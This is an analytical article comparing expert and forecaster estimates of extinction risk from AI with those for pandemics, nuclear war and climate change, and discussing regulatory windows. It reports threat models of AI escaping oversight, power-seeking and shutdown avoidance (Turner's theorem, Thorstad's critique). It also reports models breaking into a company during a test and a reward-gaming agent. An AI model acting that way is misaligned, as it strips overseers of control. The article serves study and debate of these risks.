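# How AI risk compares with pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and whether the time to regulate it is running out

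## What is being compared, and what is a regulatory window?

Researchers, governments and legislators often compare the danger from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The comparison reached a wide public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority alongside other ...".

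The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, put the number at more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers. No leader of Meta had signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The one-sentence statement in May asked for no particular measure, but an open letter two months earlier, signed by more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders, had urged laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months (Goudarzi, 2023, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*).

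The statement does not mention climate change. This is only weak evidence that the signatories thought climate change less important, because "such as" introduces examples, and the climate writer Bill McKibben and the climate scientist Alan Robock both signed. The word "extinction" does not explain the choice of examples either. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research literature, consider nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly and a natural pandemic very unlikely to be its main cause. Several scholars reach a similar conclusion about climate change.

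People who signed the sentence meant different things by it. Two days later the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not believe AI could cause human extinction. He had signed because he put AI "in the same bucket" as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and because spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics seemed to him a very low bar. Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI, objected in Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”* that such wording was bound to cause alarm and that its authors should have spelled out their concerns. Pollsters and researchers have since used the same ambiguous sentence as a survey question, including Kestin and Soares (2026) in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

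### The basic terms

A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills or seriously harms a large share of humanity. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, for example because civilisation collapses and never recovers or a worldwide tyranny never ends.

Researchers must choose how large a "large share" is, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that scholars have no single crisp definition of a global catastrophe. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 percent of the world's population, so it would count as a catastrophe under a threshold of 1 percent but not under one of 10 percent. A probability of "catastrophe" therefore means little unless the reader knows the threshold used.

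The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of the U.S. Code, defines existential risk only as the potential for human extinction. Its "global catastrophic risk" covers events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Many philosophers would call an endless tyranny an existential catastrophe, but under the statute it could only be a global catastrophe. The Act lists nuclear war, severe pandemics, abrupt climate change, supervolcanoes, asteroid or comet collisions, and emerging technologies as examples of such threats. AI falls under emerging technologies, though the list doesn't name it.

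A risk factor raises the chance of a catastrophe without being the catastrophe itself. The usual example is a war between great powers. Such a war might kill far too few people to threaten the species, but it could push the governments involved to use nuclear or biological weapons, or to fund the invention of worse ones. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) hypothesize that AI systems already in use are such a risk factor. They describe how these systems could increase dangers that existed before AI by shifting power between states, companies and citizens, and by damaging the flow of reliable information. Their argument does not depend on superhuman AI, and they do not measure how much any of these effects adds to the risk.

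### How each danger could cause a catastrophe

**AI.** People could use AI to wage more destructive wars, or AI could make hazardous research, such as work on viruses, move too fast for governments to keep up. Most extinction scenarios involve a loss of control, in which developers build a system that plans better than any human, fail to match its goals to human ones, and find that it works around their attempts to oversee it. Nothing of this kind has happened, so estimates rest on expert judgement and arguments about how such systems would behave. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that many research leaders think these outcomes highly unlikely.

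**Pandemics.** A natural disease would have to spread to nearly everyone and kill nearly everyone it infected to end the human species, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins know of no credible work that describes how one could. Researchers worry more about engineered pathogens. In one scenario, an outbreak stops the supply of food, water and power; in another, a disease with a long incubation period reaches most of humanity before anyone notices it. Past outbreaks include the influenza of 1918 and the epidemics that European colonists brought to the Americas, which killed an estimated 90 percent of the indigenous population.

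**Nuclear war.** Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from hunger. Smoke from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere, dim the sunlight for years and ruin harvests, an effect called nuclear winter. One team of modellers estimates more than 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion from one between Russia and the United States, while another team predicts much less soot and milder effects. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, but no two nuclear powers have exchanged nuclear strikes, so these estimates depend on models. The world's arsenals have shrunk from a peak of over 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,500 in 2023.

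Climate change brings drought, flooding, heatwaves, famine and disease. Their severity depends on future emissions and on how strongly the climate responds to them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change puts the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 2.5 to 4 °C. Warming could be greater still. In one model, very high carbon dioxide concentrations break up a type of low cloud, which adds another 8 °C. Scientists can measure climate change as it happens. They also have a geological record that includes a mass extinction, at the end of the Permian period, accompanied by warming and acidifying oceans, but they have no record of an industrial civilisation under such conditions.

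These four dangers also worsen one another. A world that had just been through a nuclear war would cope badly with a new disease, and climate change may aggravate other threats. AI has especially many of these links. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race between the United States and China to build superhuman AI could make nuclear war more likely. Military AI shortens the time to decide in a crisis and may tempt governments to automate the launch of weapons. Because nobody can count AI capability the way inspectors count missiles, each side may also misjudge its strength, or fear that the other will soon be able to destroy its nuclear forces. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, doubts that even a superhuman AI could overcome a nuclear power's countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues reply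 that the fear alone could make a government quick to attack.

If a terrorist group uses AI to help design a virus, the deaths could count under AI, pandemics, or both. A ranking that lists these dangers separately needs a convention for counting such cases.

### Five criteria, several rankings

Even with the rows settled, "a greater risk" can mean several things. The four dangers in the table below are hypothetical, and their figures are invented.

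| | Chance this century | Average deaths if it happens | Deaths in the worst case | Expected deaths | Range of expert estimates of the chance | Expected deaths averted by an extra $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger A | 50% | 20 million | 200 million | 10 million | 40–60% | 40,000 |
| Danger B | 10% | 300 million | 2 billion | 30 million | 2–30% | 10,000 |
| Danger C | 2% | 1 billion | 5 billion | 20 million | 1–4% | 100,000 |
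| Danger D | 0.1% | 8 billion | 8 billion | 8 million | 0.001–10% | 30,000 |

A danger's expected deaths are its probability multiplied by the average number of deaths if it happens. Danger B has the most expected deaths. Danger A is the most likely and has the mildest worst case. Danger D would kill everyone, but it is the least likely and has the fewest expected deaths.

The last two columns matter most for decisions. Experts disagree about danger D by a factor of ten thousand, so its expected deaths could be anywhere from 80,000 to 800 million, and the upper figure would far exceed the other three dangers combined. A government might reasonably spend its research money on D first. An extra billion dollars for prevention, however, does the most good against danger C. It does the least good against danger B, which has the most expected deaths, perhaps because governments already fund the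 measures that work, or because no one has found any.

Expected deaths also leave out people who have not been born. Philosophers who give great weight to future generations may rank danger D first even at 0.1 percent, because extinction would also prevent all later lives. Critics reply that counting this way diverts attention from people who are suffering now.

The 2023 statement is compatible with several of these orderings. A signatory could think AI less likely than a pandemic to cause any deaths and still want it treated as a priority, because of the worst case or because so little money goes to preventing it. Schneier's remark about equal effort was about budgets. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, also spoke of effort in the center's press release, asking for as much as the world had devoted to reducing the risk of nuclear war.

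### Policy window and technical window

A law against a danger, however high that danger ranks, helps only if a legislature can pass it and authorities can still make it work. People who warn that the time to regulate AI is running out may mean that legislatures will soon be unable to pass such a law, or that authorities will soon be unable to make it work. Evidence for one of these claims is poor evidence for the other.

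A policy window is a period in which a law on a subject has a real chance of passing. The term comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who argued that policy changes when three largely independent streams meet: a problem that people recognise, a proposal that could solve it, and favourable politics. The window can close when the politics change, even if the problem is just as serious. Martino et al. (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sexually Explicit Content*, apply this framework to age ratings for songs, where the streams are documented harm to children, software that can rate lyrics, and support across party lines.

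*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written at the request of the state's governor, applies the idea to AI. One of its main lessons is that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely." The argument is partly about politics and partly about technology, and it draws on the history of the internet, where early design choices shaped what later governance could do.

The technical window is the period in which a law, once passed, could still be enforced and still prevent the harm. Barnett (2026) examines when it might close in *The Closing Window*. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose president, Nate Soares, co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett starts from the premise that governments may one day want to halt the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. He considers a scheme in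 which states would ban training models with more than a set amount of computing power, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and check one another's compliance.

The scheme depends on training a model taking far more chips than running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of a few can run the finished model. Inspectors can find a building with 100,000 chips, but they would have little hope of finding every small cluster.

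Barnett sorts the ways governments could lose control into four groups: untracked hardware, training methods that fall below the computing limit, the creation of dangerous models, and political obstacles. He considers lobbying by AI companies reversible, the spread of untracked chips difficult to reverse, and progress in training methods almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can unlearn a technique. Published estimates suggest that this progress cuts the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years.

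By this account the technical window is still open, because most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres and a small number of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. Barnett concedes that it may be impossible to know when the point of no return will come, so the case for haste rests more on caution than on a known date. That case also applies much more to some laws than to others. A ban on training needs inspectors who can count chips, but a law that makes companies liable for damage or requires them to report on their safety work depends far less on that, and could remain enforceable long after a ban no longer was.

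One window can be open while the other is shut. Today's concentration of chips would make strict regulation possible even in a year when no legislature had a majority for it. Conversely, suppose a developer publishes a powerful model for anyone to download, and a year later someone uses it to cause a disaster. Public anger might push parliament to pass a severe law within weeks, but by then copies of the model would be on thousands of private computers. The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology is easy to steer before its effects are known and hard to steer afterwards. It suggests that this order of events may be common, because the harm that persuades legislators to act is also a sign that the technology has spread.

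In 2023, Hendrycks drew a parallel with COVID-19, arguing that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before it arrived. A government that recognizes the danger only after a pandemic can at least prepare for the next one. But once a catastrophically dangerous model is in circulation, Barnett thinks there is almost no chance of reversing that.

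## How do experts and forecasters rank AI against pandemics, nuclear war and climate change?

### Two early rankings

In July 2008, people at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford answered an informal questionnaire. For several kinds of disaster, they gave their best guess at the chance of at least 1 million deaths, at least 1 billion deaths and human extinction before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) published the median answers in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*. A median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked, so a few extreme guesses barely affect it.

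| Median chance before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
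| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

AI's rank depends on the size of the disaster. The participants thought a natural pandemic was six times as likely as AI to kill a million people, but they thought AI was a hundred times as likely as a natural pandemic to cause human extinction. They gave AI a 5 percent chance of killing a billion people and the same chance of causing extinction. Presumably they reasoned that if people lost control of an AI so completely that it killed a billion of them, nobody could stop it afterwards. A nuclear war or a disease leaves survivors, and the medians for both drop steeply between the last two columns.

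Sandberg and Bostrom cautioned readers against relying heavily on the results. They left out blank answers, so the published medians are too high if some people skipped a question because they thought the chance was zero. People who attend a conference on catastrophes probably also expect more of them than most researchers do. The questionnaire didn't ask about climate change, so the survey has no median for it, though several participants added climate disasters when asked what else belonged on the list.

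Twelve years later the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published estimates of his own in his book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 6, as Axios reported in *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020). EA Crux Project's *Toby Ord*, an online profile, lists his figures for the separate dangers:

| Danger | Ord's chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years |
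|---|---|
| AI whose goals do not match human ones | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |

Ord puts the risk from AI a hundred times higher than the risk from nuclear war or climate change. Much of the gap comes from his choice to estimate existential catastrophe, which would not include a nuclear war that killed 5 billion people if the survivors eventually rebuilt. With a threshold of a billion deaths, nuclear war would rank much closer to AI, and in the Oxford survey it ranked above AI.

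Ord also assumed that humanity will recognise these dangers and work to reduce them, and he thinks the total risk would be about twice as high without that work. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning not to treat the numbers as objective or precise. He said they should only convey the right order of magnitude. By that standard, the table supports the claim that AI and engineered pandemics pose far greater risks than nuclear war and climate change. It gives much weaker support to the claim that AI poses a greater risk than engineered pandemics, because a factor of three is within the error Ord allowed himself.

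### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Ord worked alone, and the Oxford participants answered on the spot. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran a much more laborious exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between June and October 2022. It brought together 169 people, according to FRI's series *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. About half were experts on the dangers in question, typically from universities, research laboratories and think tanks. The others were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on questions looking up to about two years ahead.

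FRI recruited both experts and superforecasters because there are reasons to trust and to doubt each group. Experts know the subject, but they often chose it because it worried them. Superforecasters have shown that they can estimate probabilities well, but mostly on questions about politics and economics that were soon resolved.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an economic study that relies on the tournament's forecasts of biological disasters, describes how the tournament worked. Participants faced 59 questions and first submitted forecasts on their own. FRI then put them into online groups, with superforecasters and experts kept separate, where they debated and could revise their forecasts. It then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of debate and revision.

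Because forecasts made in 2022 about 2100 can't be checked for decades, FRI paid participants bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. It calls the second skill "intersubjective accuracy" and is testing whether it is an early sign of a reliable long-range forecaster.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people based on the 2022 population. Extinction is a narrower outcome than Ord's existential catastrophe.

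The medians below for all causes combined come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The figures for nuclear war were posted under that announcement by readers who had the full report. The figures for AI come from two secondary accounts, Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)* for extinction and You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* for catastrophe. The two accounts differ on one number, the experts' median for extinction from AI, which is 3 percent in Longterm Wiki and 3.9 percent in the Field Guide.

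| Median chance by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 9% | 20% | 2 |
| Catastrophe from AI | about 2% | 12% | about 5 |
| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |

Experts and superforecasters both consider AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. But the experts' median estimate is seven or eight times the superforecasters' for both dangers. FRI reports that the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, which is true in percentage points, but the nuclear estimates are close mainly because both are small.

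Forecasters disagree about where engineered pathogens rank. The superforecasters gave them a 0.8 percent chance of causing a catastrophe but only a 0.01 percent chance of causing extinction. They considered nuclear war about seven times as likely to wipe out humanity. Ord instead considers engineered pandemics more than thirty times as dangerous as nuclear war. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* notes substantial disagreement between the superforecasters and the experts over biological disasters.

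The largest differences, of a factor of ten or more, are between Ord and the superforecasters over the risks from the two newest technologies. His figure for AI is about 26 times theirs, and his figure for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times theirs. His figures include permanent collapse and tyranny, which theirs leave out, but those outcomes would have to be hundreds of times likelier than extinction to explain the gap on pandemics. They nearly agree on nuclear war, which he puts at 0.1 percent and they put at 0.074 percent.

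The tournament had questions on global temperature and the cost of green technology, but it did not list man-made climate change as a separate cause of extinction. Only Ord's ranking, of the three, includes an estimate for climate change, so anyone who cites the rankings as evidence that AI is a greater existential danger than climate change is relying on one philosopher's judgement.

#### Why the debates changed so little

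FRI found that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money for persuading others. Several participants blamed the format in comments under the announcement. They had argued in written threads with a dozen mostly anonymous users, and replies often took more than a week. One had spent about 90 minutes on one initial forecast about pandemics and said that most people's notes looked hastily written. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

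About 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often prioritize preventing extinction. This may have raised the experts' estimates for AI. It does not obviously explain their high estimate for nuclear war, because one commenter had expected people from that movement to give a lower one.

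A better format might not have helped much, because the disagreement was fundamental. FRI compared the forecasters most and least worried about AI and found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators, but the two groups drew opposite conclusions about the century. One commenter said they differed over whether to take the "inside view" or the "outside view". A forecaster who takes the inside view reasons from the details of the case, for example that a system that outplans every human would be hard to stop. One who takes the outside view asks how often anything of the kind has happened, and notes that humanity has survived every danger so far.

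Participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear disasters. Much of the variation therefore comes from how dangerous people think the century is in general, which affects the size of their estimates more than how they rank the dangers. The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates for every danger.

These forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI has since advanced faster than either group expected. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent, according to FRI's review of the first results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. That is a reason to treat the old AI figures with care, though progress in mathematics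 does not by itself show how likely AI is to kill anyone.

### What AI researchers say about AI alone

The largest body of newer evidence comes from people who build and study AI, and none of it ranks AI against other risks. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she explains in the group's *FAQ*. In her best-known question, she asks them for the chance that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The wording includes a future in which people survive but no longer control their affairs, and it specifies no year.

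AI Impacts collected the newest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The figures here come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results. The researchers emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They received 2,052 responses, about 10 percent, and analysed 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. The median answer to the extinction question was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 percent. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or higher, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or higher.

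The median doubled, but this probably overstates how far opinion moved, because people answering such questions like round numbers and many choose either 5 or 10. Grace (2022) had already noticed the effect. In that year's survey, the median was 5 percent for extinction from AI in general and 10 percent for extinction or disempowerment because humans fail to control AI, although the general question ought to include the specific one. Different people had answered the two questions, and she suggested that the middle of the distribution lay close to the line between 5 and 10. A small shift in opinion can then double the median. In 2023, between 38 and 51 percent of researchers, depending on the wording, already put the risk at 10 percent or more.

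The spread of estimates matters more than the median. A quarter of the researchers in the December 2024 survey estimated 1 percent or less, and another quarter estimated 25 percent or more, according to a chart Hanania discusses in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. One of his readers replied that a 2 percent and a 17 percent chance of extinction would call for very similar policies, namely a large effort to reduce the risk.

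The AI researchers' 10 percent and the tournament experts' 3 percent come from different questions, so the gap doesn't show that worry has tripled. The tournament asked about extinction by 2100, while AI Impacts also counts disempowerment and sets no deadline, and both differences raise its figure. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the AI Impacts sample, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts drew its list from. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he refused to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought the questions presupposed the danger.

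In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question. Kauk points out that the models probably learned the number from texts about these polls, so their agreement with the human median is not independent confirmation.

#### Newer surveys with different thresholds

In late 2025, the MIT AI Risk Initiative and its partners asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 AI risks with one another. They used the Delphi method, in which participants rate each item anonymously, read one another's reasoning and rate it again. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, if governments and companies carry on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic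 Risks By 2030* lists the three highest as AI with dangerous capabilities (21.5 percent), weapons and cyberattacks (21 percent) and concentration of power (18 percent).

The MIT study set a much lower threshold for catastrophe than the tournament did, which helps explain why its numbers look far more alarming than the tournament's 12 percent by 2100. A million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses was enough, and a single severe hurricane can cause losses that large. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* adds that civilisation-scale harm to democracy or privacy also qualified. The tournament required about 800 million deaths. COVID-19 passed the MIT study's threshold several times over but did not meet the tournament's. The MIT study is most useful for how it ranks the risks against one another and for its estimates of how much safeguards would help. When the experts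 assumed that society had adopted cost-effective safeguards, their estimates fell for all 24 risks but stayed above 5 percent.

In late spring 2026 FRI went back to the higher threshold, asking experts and experienced forecasters for the chance that AI will cause a disaster that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population. Bloomberg, in an article that Insider.gr ran in Greek as *Bloomberg*, calls FRI's surveys the best attempt it knows of to answer whether AI will kill everyone. Its own answer is "probably not", though it considers the odds still worryingly high.

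The respondents gave those answers before OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Since then, some insiders have put the risk much higher than the forecasters did in 2022. The head of one of Anthropic's safety research teams said publicly in September that he saw a more than 10 percent chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade.

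Cybernews, a technology publication, polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4 percent found it very plausible that an AI system able to improve itself could become a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3 percent found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8 percent found it not plausible at all. Because the sample was small and Cybernews asked about plausibility instead of probability, the poll cannot show whether researchers have raised their estimates since December 2024.

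#### Why AI experts disagree

One explanation is that the two sides have read different things. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), a blog post, cites a survey of AI experts in which only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence". This is the argument that an advanced system would seek resources and try to avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. It underlies many scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The post adds that experts who are more familiar with such arguments worry more.

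The pattern may arise because the arguments are good and persuade people who study them, or because people who already fear AI seek out the literature on its dangers while colleagues who find the idea far-fetched don't read it. A survey at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would have to give the arguments to people who had not met them and see whether their estimates changed. The 2022 tournament came closest to doing this, and few of its participants changed their estimates.

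Experts also answer differently when the question doesn't name a danger. Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their worries, and only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. Portfolio points out that this does not contradict AI Impacts' results. A researcher can think there is a 10 percent chance of disaster at some unstated date and still worry more about something happening now.

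AI Impacts' respondents showed the same priorities. When asked about the next thirty years, 83 percent thought that AI's help in spreading false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Around 70 percent said the same about dangerous groups using AI to obtain powerful tools such as engineered viruses, but only 46 percent said so about a powerful AI with badly set goals. Many of these researchers may therefore think that if AI causes mass death, it will most likely be through a pandemic.

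## Can these probabilities be compared at all?

Toby Ord's table lists a 1 in 10,000 chance of existential catastrophe from natural pandemics and a 1 in 10 chance from AI. These two estimates are based on very different evidence.

### Base rates, physical models and judgement

Natural pandemics have a base rate, which is the frequency of similar events in the past. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries, and no disease has wiped them out. If disease had posed a 1 percent risk of extinction in every century, the chance of surviving this long would have been less than one in ten trillion. At 0.05 percent, the Oxford participants' figure for this century, it would have been about 22 percent. The record rules out a high natural risk, but it is consistent with both 0.05 percent and 0.01 percent. It may also be a poor guide to the present, because for most of that time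 people didn't live in cities or travel by air. Wars have a shorter record, and climate scientists can check their physical models against measured temperatures.

An AI takeover has no such record or model. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to point to past cases, as a car insurer does. For AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons, but Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can tell from these whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. The second is to reason from a theory. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and physics lets them extrapolate to large ones. The risk from AI depends on inventions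 and political decisions, for which nobody has equations.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record cannot show whether to believe their estimates of very small risks. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and a rival who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million event. The two answer different sets of questions, about events of every degree of likelihood. To be 95 percent sure of seeing the first forecaster score better, an observer would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score, two common scoring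 rules.

Those numbers depend heavily on how the test is set up. If both forecasters answer the same questions, luck affects them in similar ways, and only about 100,000 questions are needed with the logarithmic score. If every question also concerns an event with a chance below 1 percent, about 1,000 are enough. Researchers could collect that many questions about ordinary rare events, but not about events that resemble an AI takeover.

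Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of these numbers. They recommend measures that would help even if the risk were negligible. One reader commented under their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or that they would increase it, yet Narayanan and Kapoor claim both. They put the burden of proof on those who want to limit other people's freedom. That is a view about what governments may legitimately do, and it doesn't make a low estimate more reliable than a high one.

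Their objection also applies, less strongly, to nuclear war and engineered pandemics. No two nuclear powers have exchanged nuclear strikes, and no pandemic has been confirmed to result from the deliberate release of an engineered pathogen. Forecasters have some relevant history for both, including close calls and laboratory accidents, but they still have to guess how a small event would become a global one.

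Another reader pointed out that a probability is useful for policy only if it is clear what protection it assumes. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids if nobody tries to deflect one, and they can model climate change without measures to cut emissions. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable so that people will buy them. Ord's estimates assume that humanity will respond to each danger, so comparing his figure for AI with a climate scenario that assumes no response would exaggerate the danger from climate change.

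### Who makes the estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high because of who makes them. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. A similar bias among election forecasters would become obvious after a few elections, but nobody can check forecasts of extinction that way.

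Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the most influential research on existential risk relies on three uncommon beliefs: that humans should use technology to become something better than human, that the best future is the one with the most total well-being, and that effects on the far future can matter more than saving people alive today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's original definition of existential catastrophe includes failing to reach "technological maturity", so a billion years of sustainable and equal life with little new technology would count as one, just as extinction in a nuclear war would.

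Few people seem to share these beliefs. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also warn of "response risk", the danger that researchers who fear one catastrophe will recommend measures that do more harm than good.

Such values can change a ranking even when everyone agrees on what is likely to happen. Someone who counts technological stagnation as a catastrophe might regard a permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI as a danger in itself. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of extinction. The tournament partly did this by asking about deaths, so their criticism applies more to Ord's figures, which include the loss of humanity's potential.

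Self-selection probably has less effect on how the dangers rank. The tournament's experts and superforecasters gave about the same ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk, although the experts were far more likely to have attended effective altruism meetings. This is some evidence that the movement's influence does not explain the ranking, but a bias about AI in particular could have affected both groups.

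### The argument that AI would seek power

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines one of the two most central arguments for existential risk from AI. He uses a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which has six steps:

1. By 2070, people will be able to build and afford powerful AI systems that pursue goals.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. Systems with the right goals will be much harder to build than systems with wrong goals that still look attractive to use.
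4. Some of the systems with wrong goals will seek power over humans.
5. They will go on to disempower humanity completely.
6. That loss of power will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each step conditional on the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. Someone who gives every step 80 percent gets a total risk of 26 percent. At 60 percent per step the total is about 5 percent, and at 40 percent it is 0.4 percent, close to the superforecasters' median for extinction. Moderate disagreement at each step can therefore change the total by a factor of 64.

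Thorstad disputes the usual defense of steps 3 and 4, which appeals to instrumental convergence. He accepts that power is useful for many goals, but denies that a system would therefore seek it by any means. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument works only if AI systems care so little about anything else that they would permanently disempower humanity to get what they want.

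Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to support the argument with mathematics. They modelled an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each. The agent cannot leave a shutdown state, while other states leave many options open. They proved that, for most ways of redistributing the rewards among the states, an agent does better by keeping its options open, and therefore by avoiding shutdown.

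Thorstad replies that engineers do not pick an agent's rewards at random. There are many more ways to commit a crime against an old lady crossing the road than to help her, but that doesn't make a crime likely. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most agents would choose to go there. So either this would be an easy way to make AI safe, or counting options is a poor guide to what an AI will do.

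Defenders of the argument also give examples of training that went wrong. In one, an agent rewarded for opening chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad thinks such examples depend on very simple systems. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

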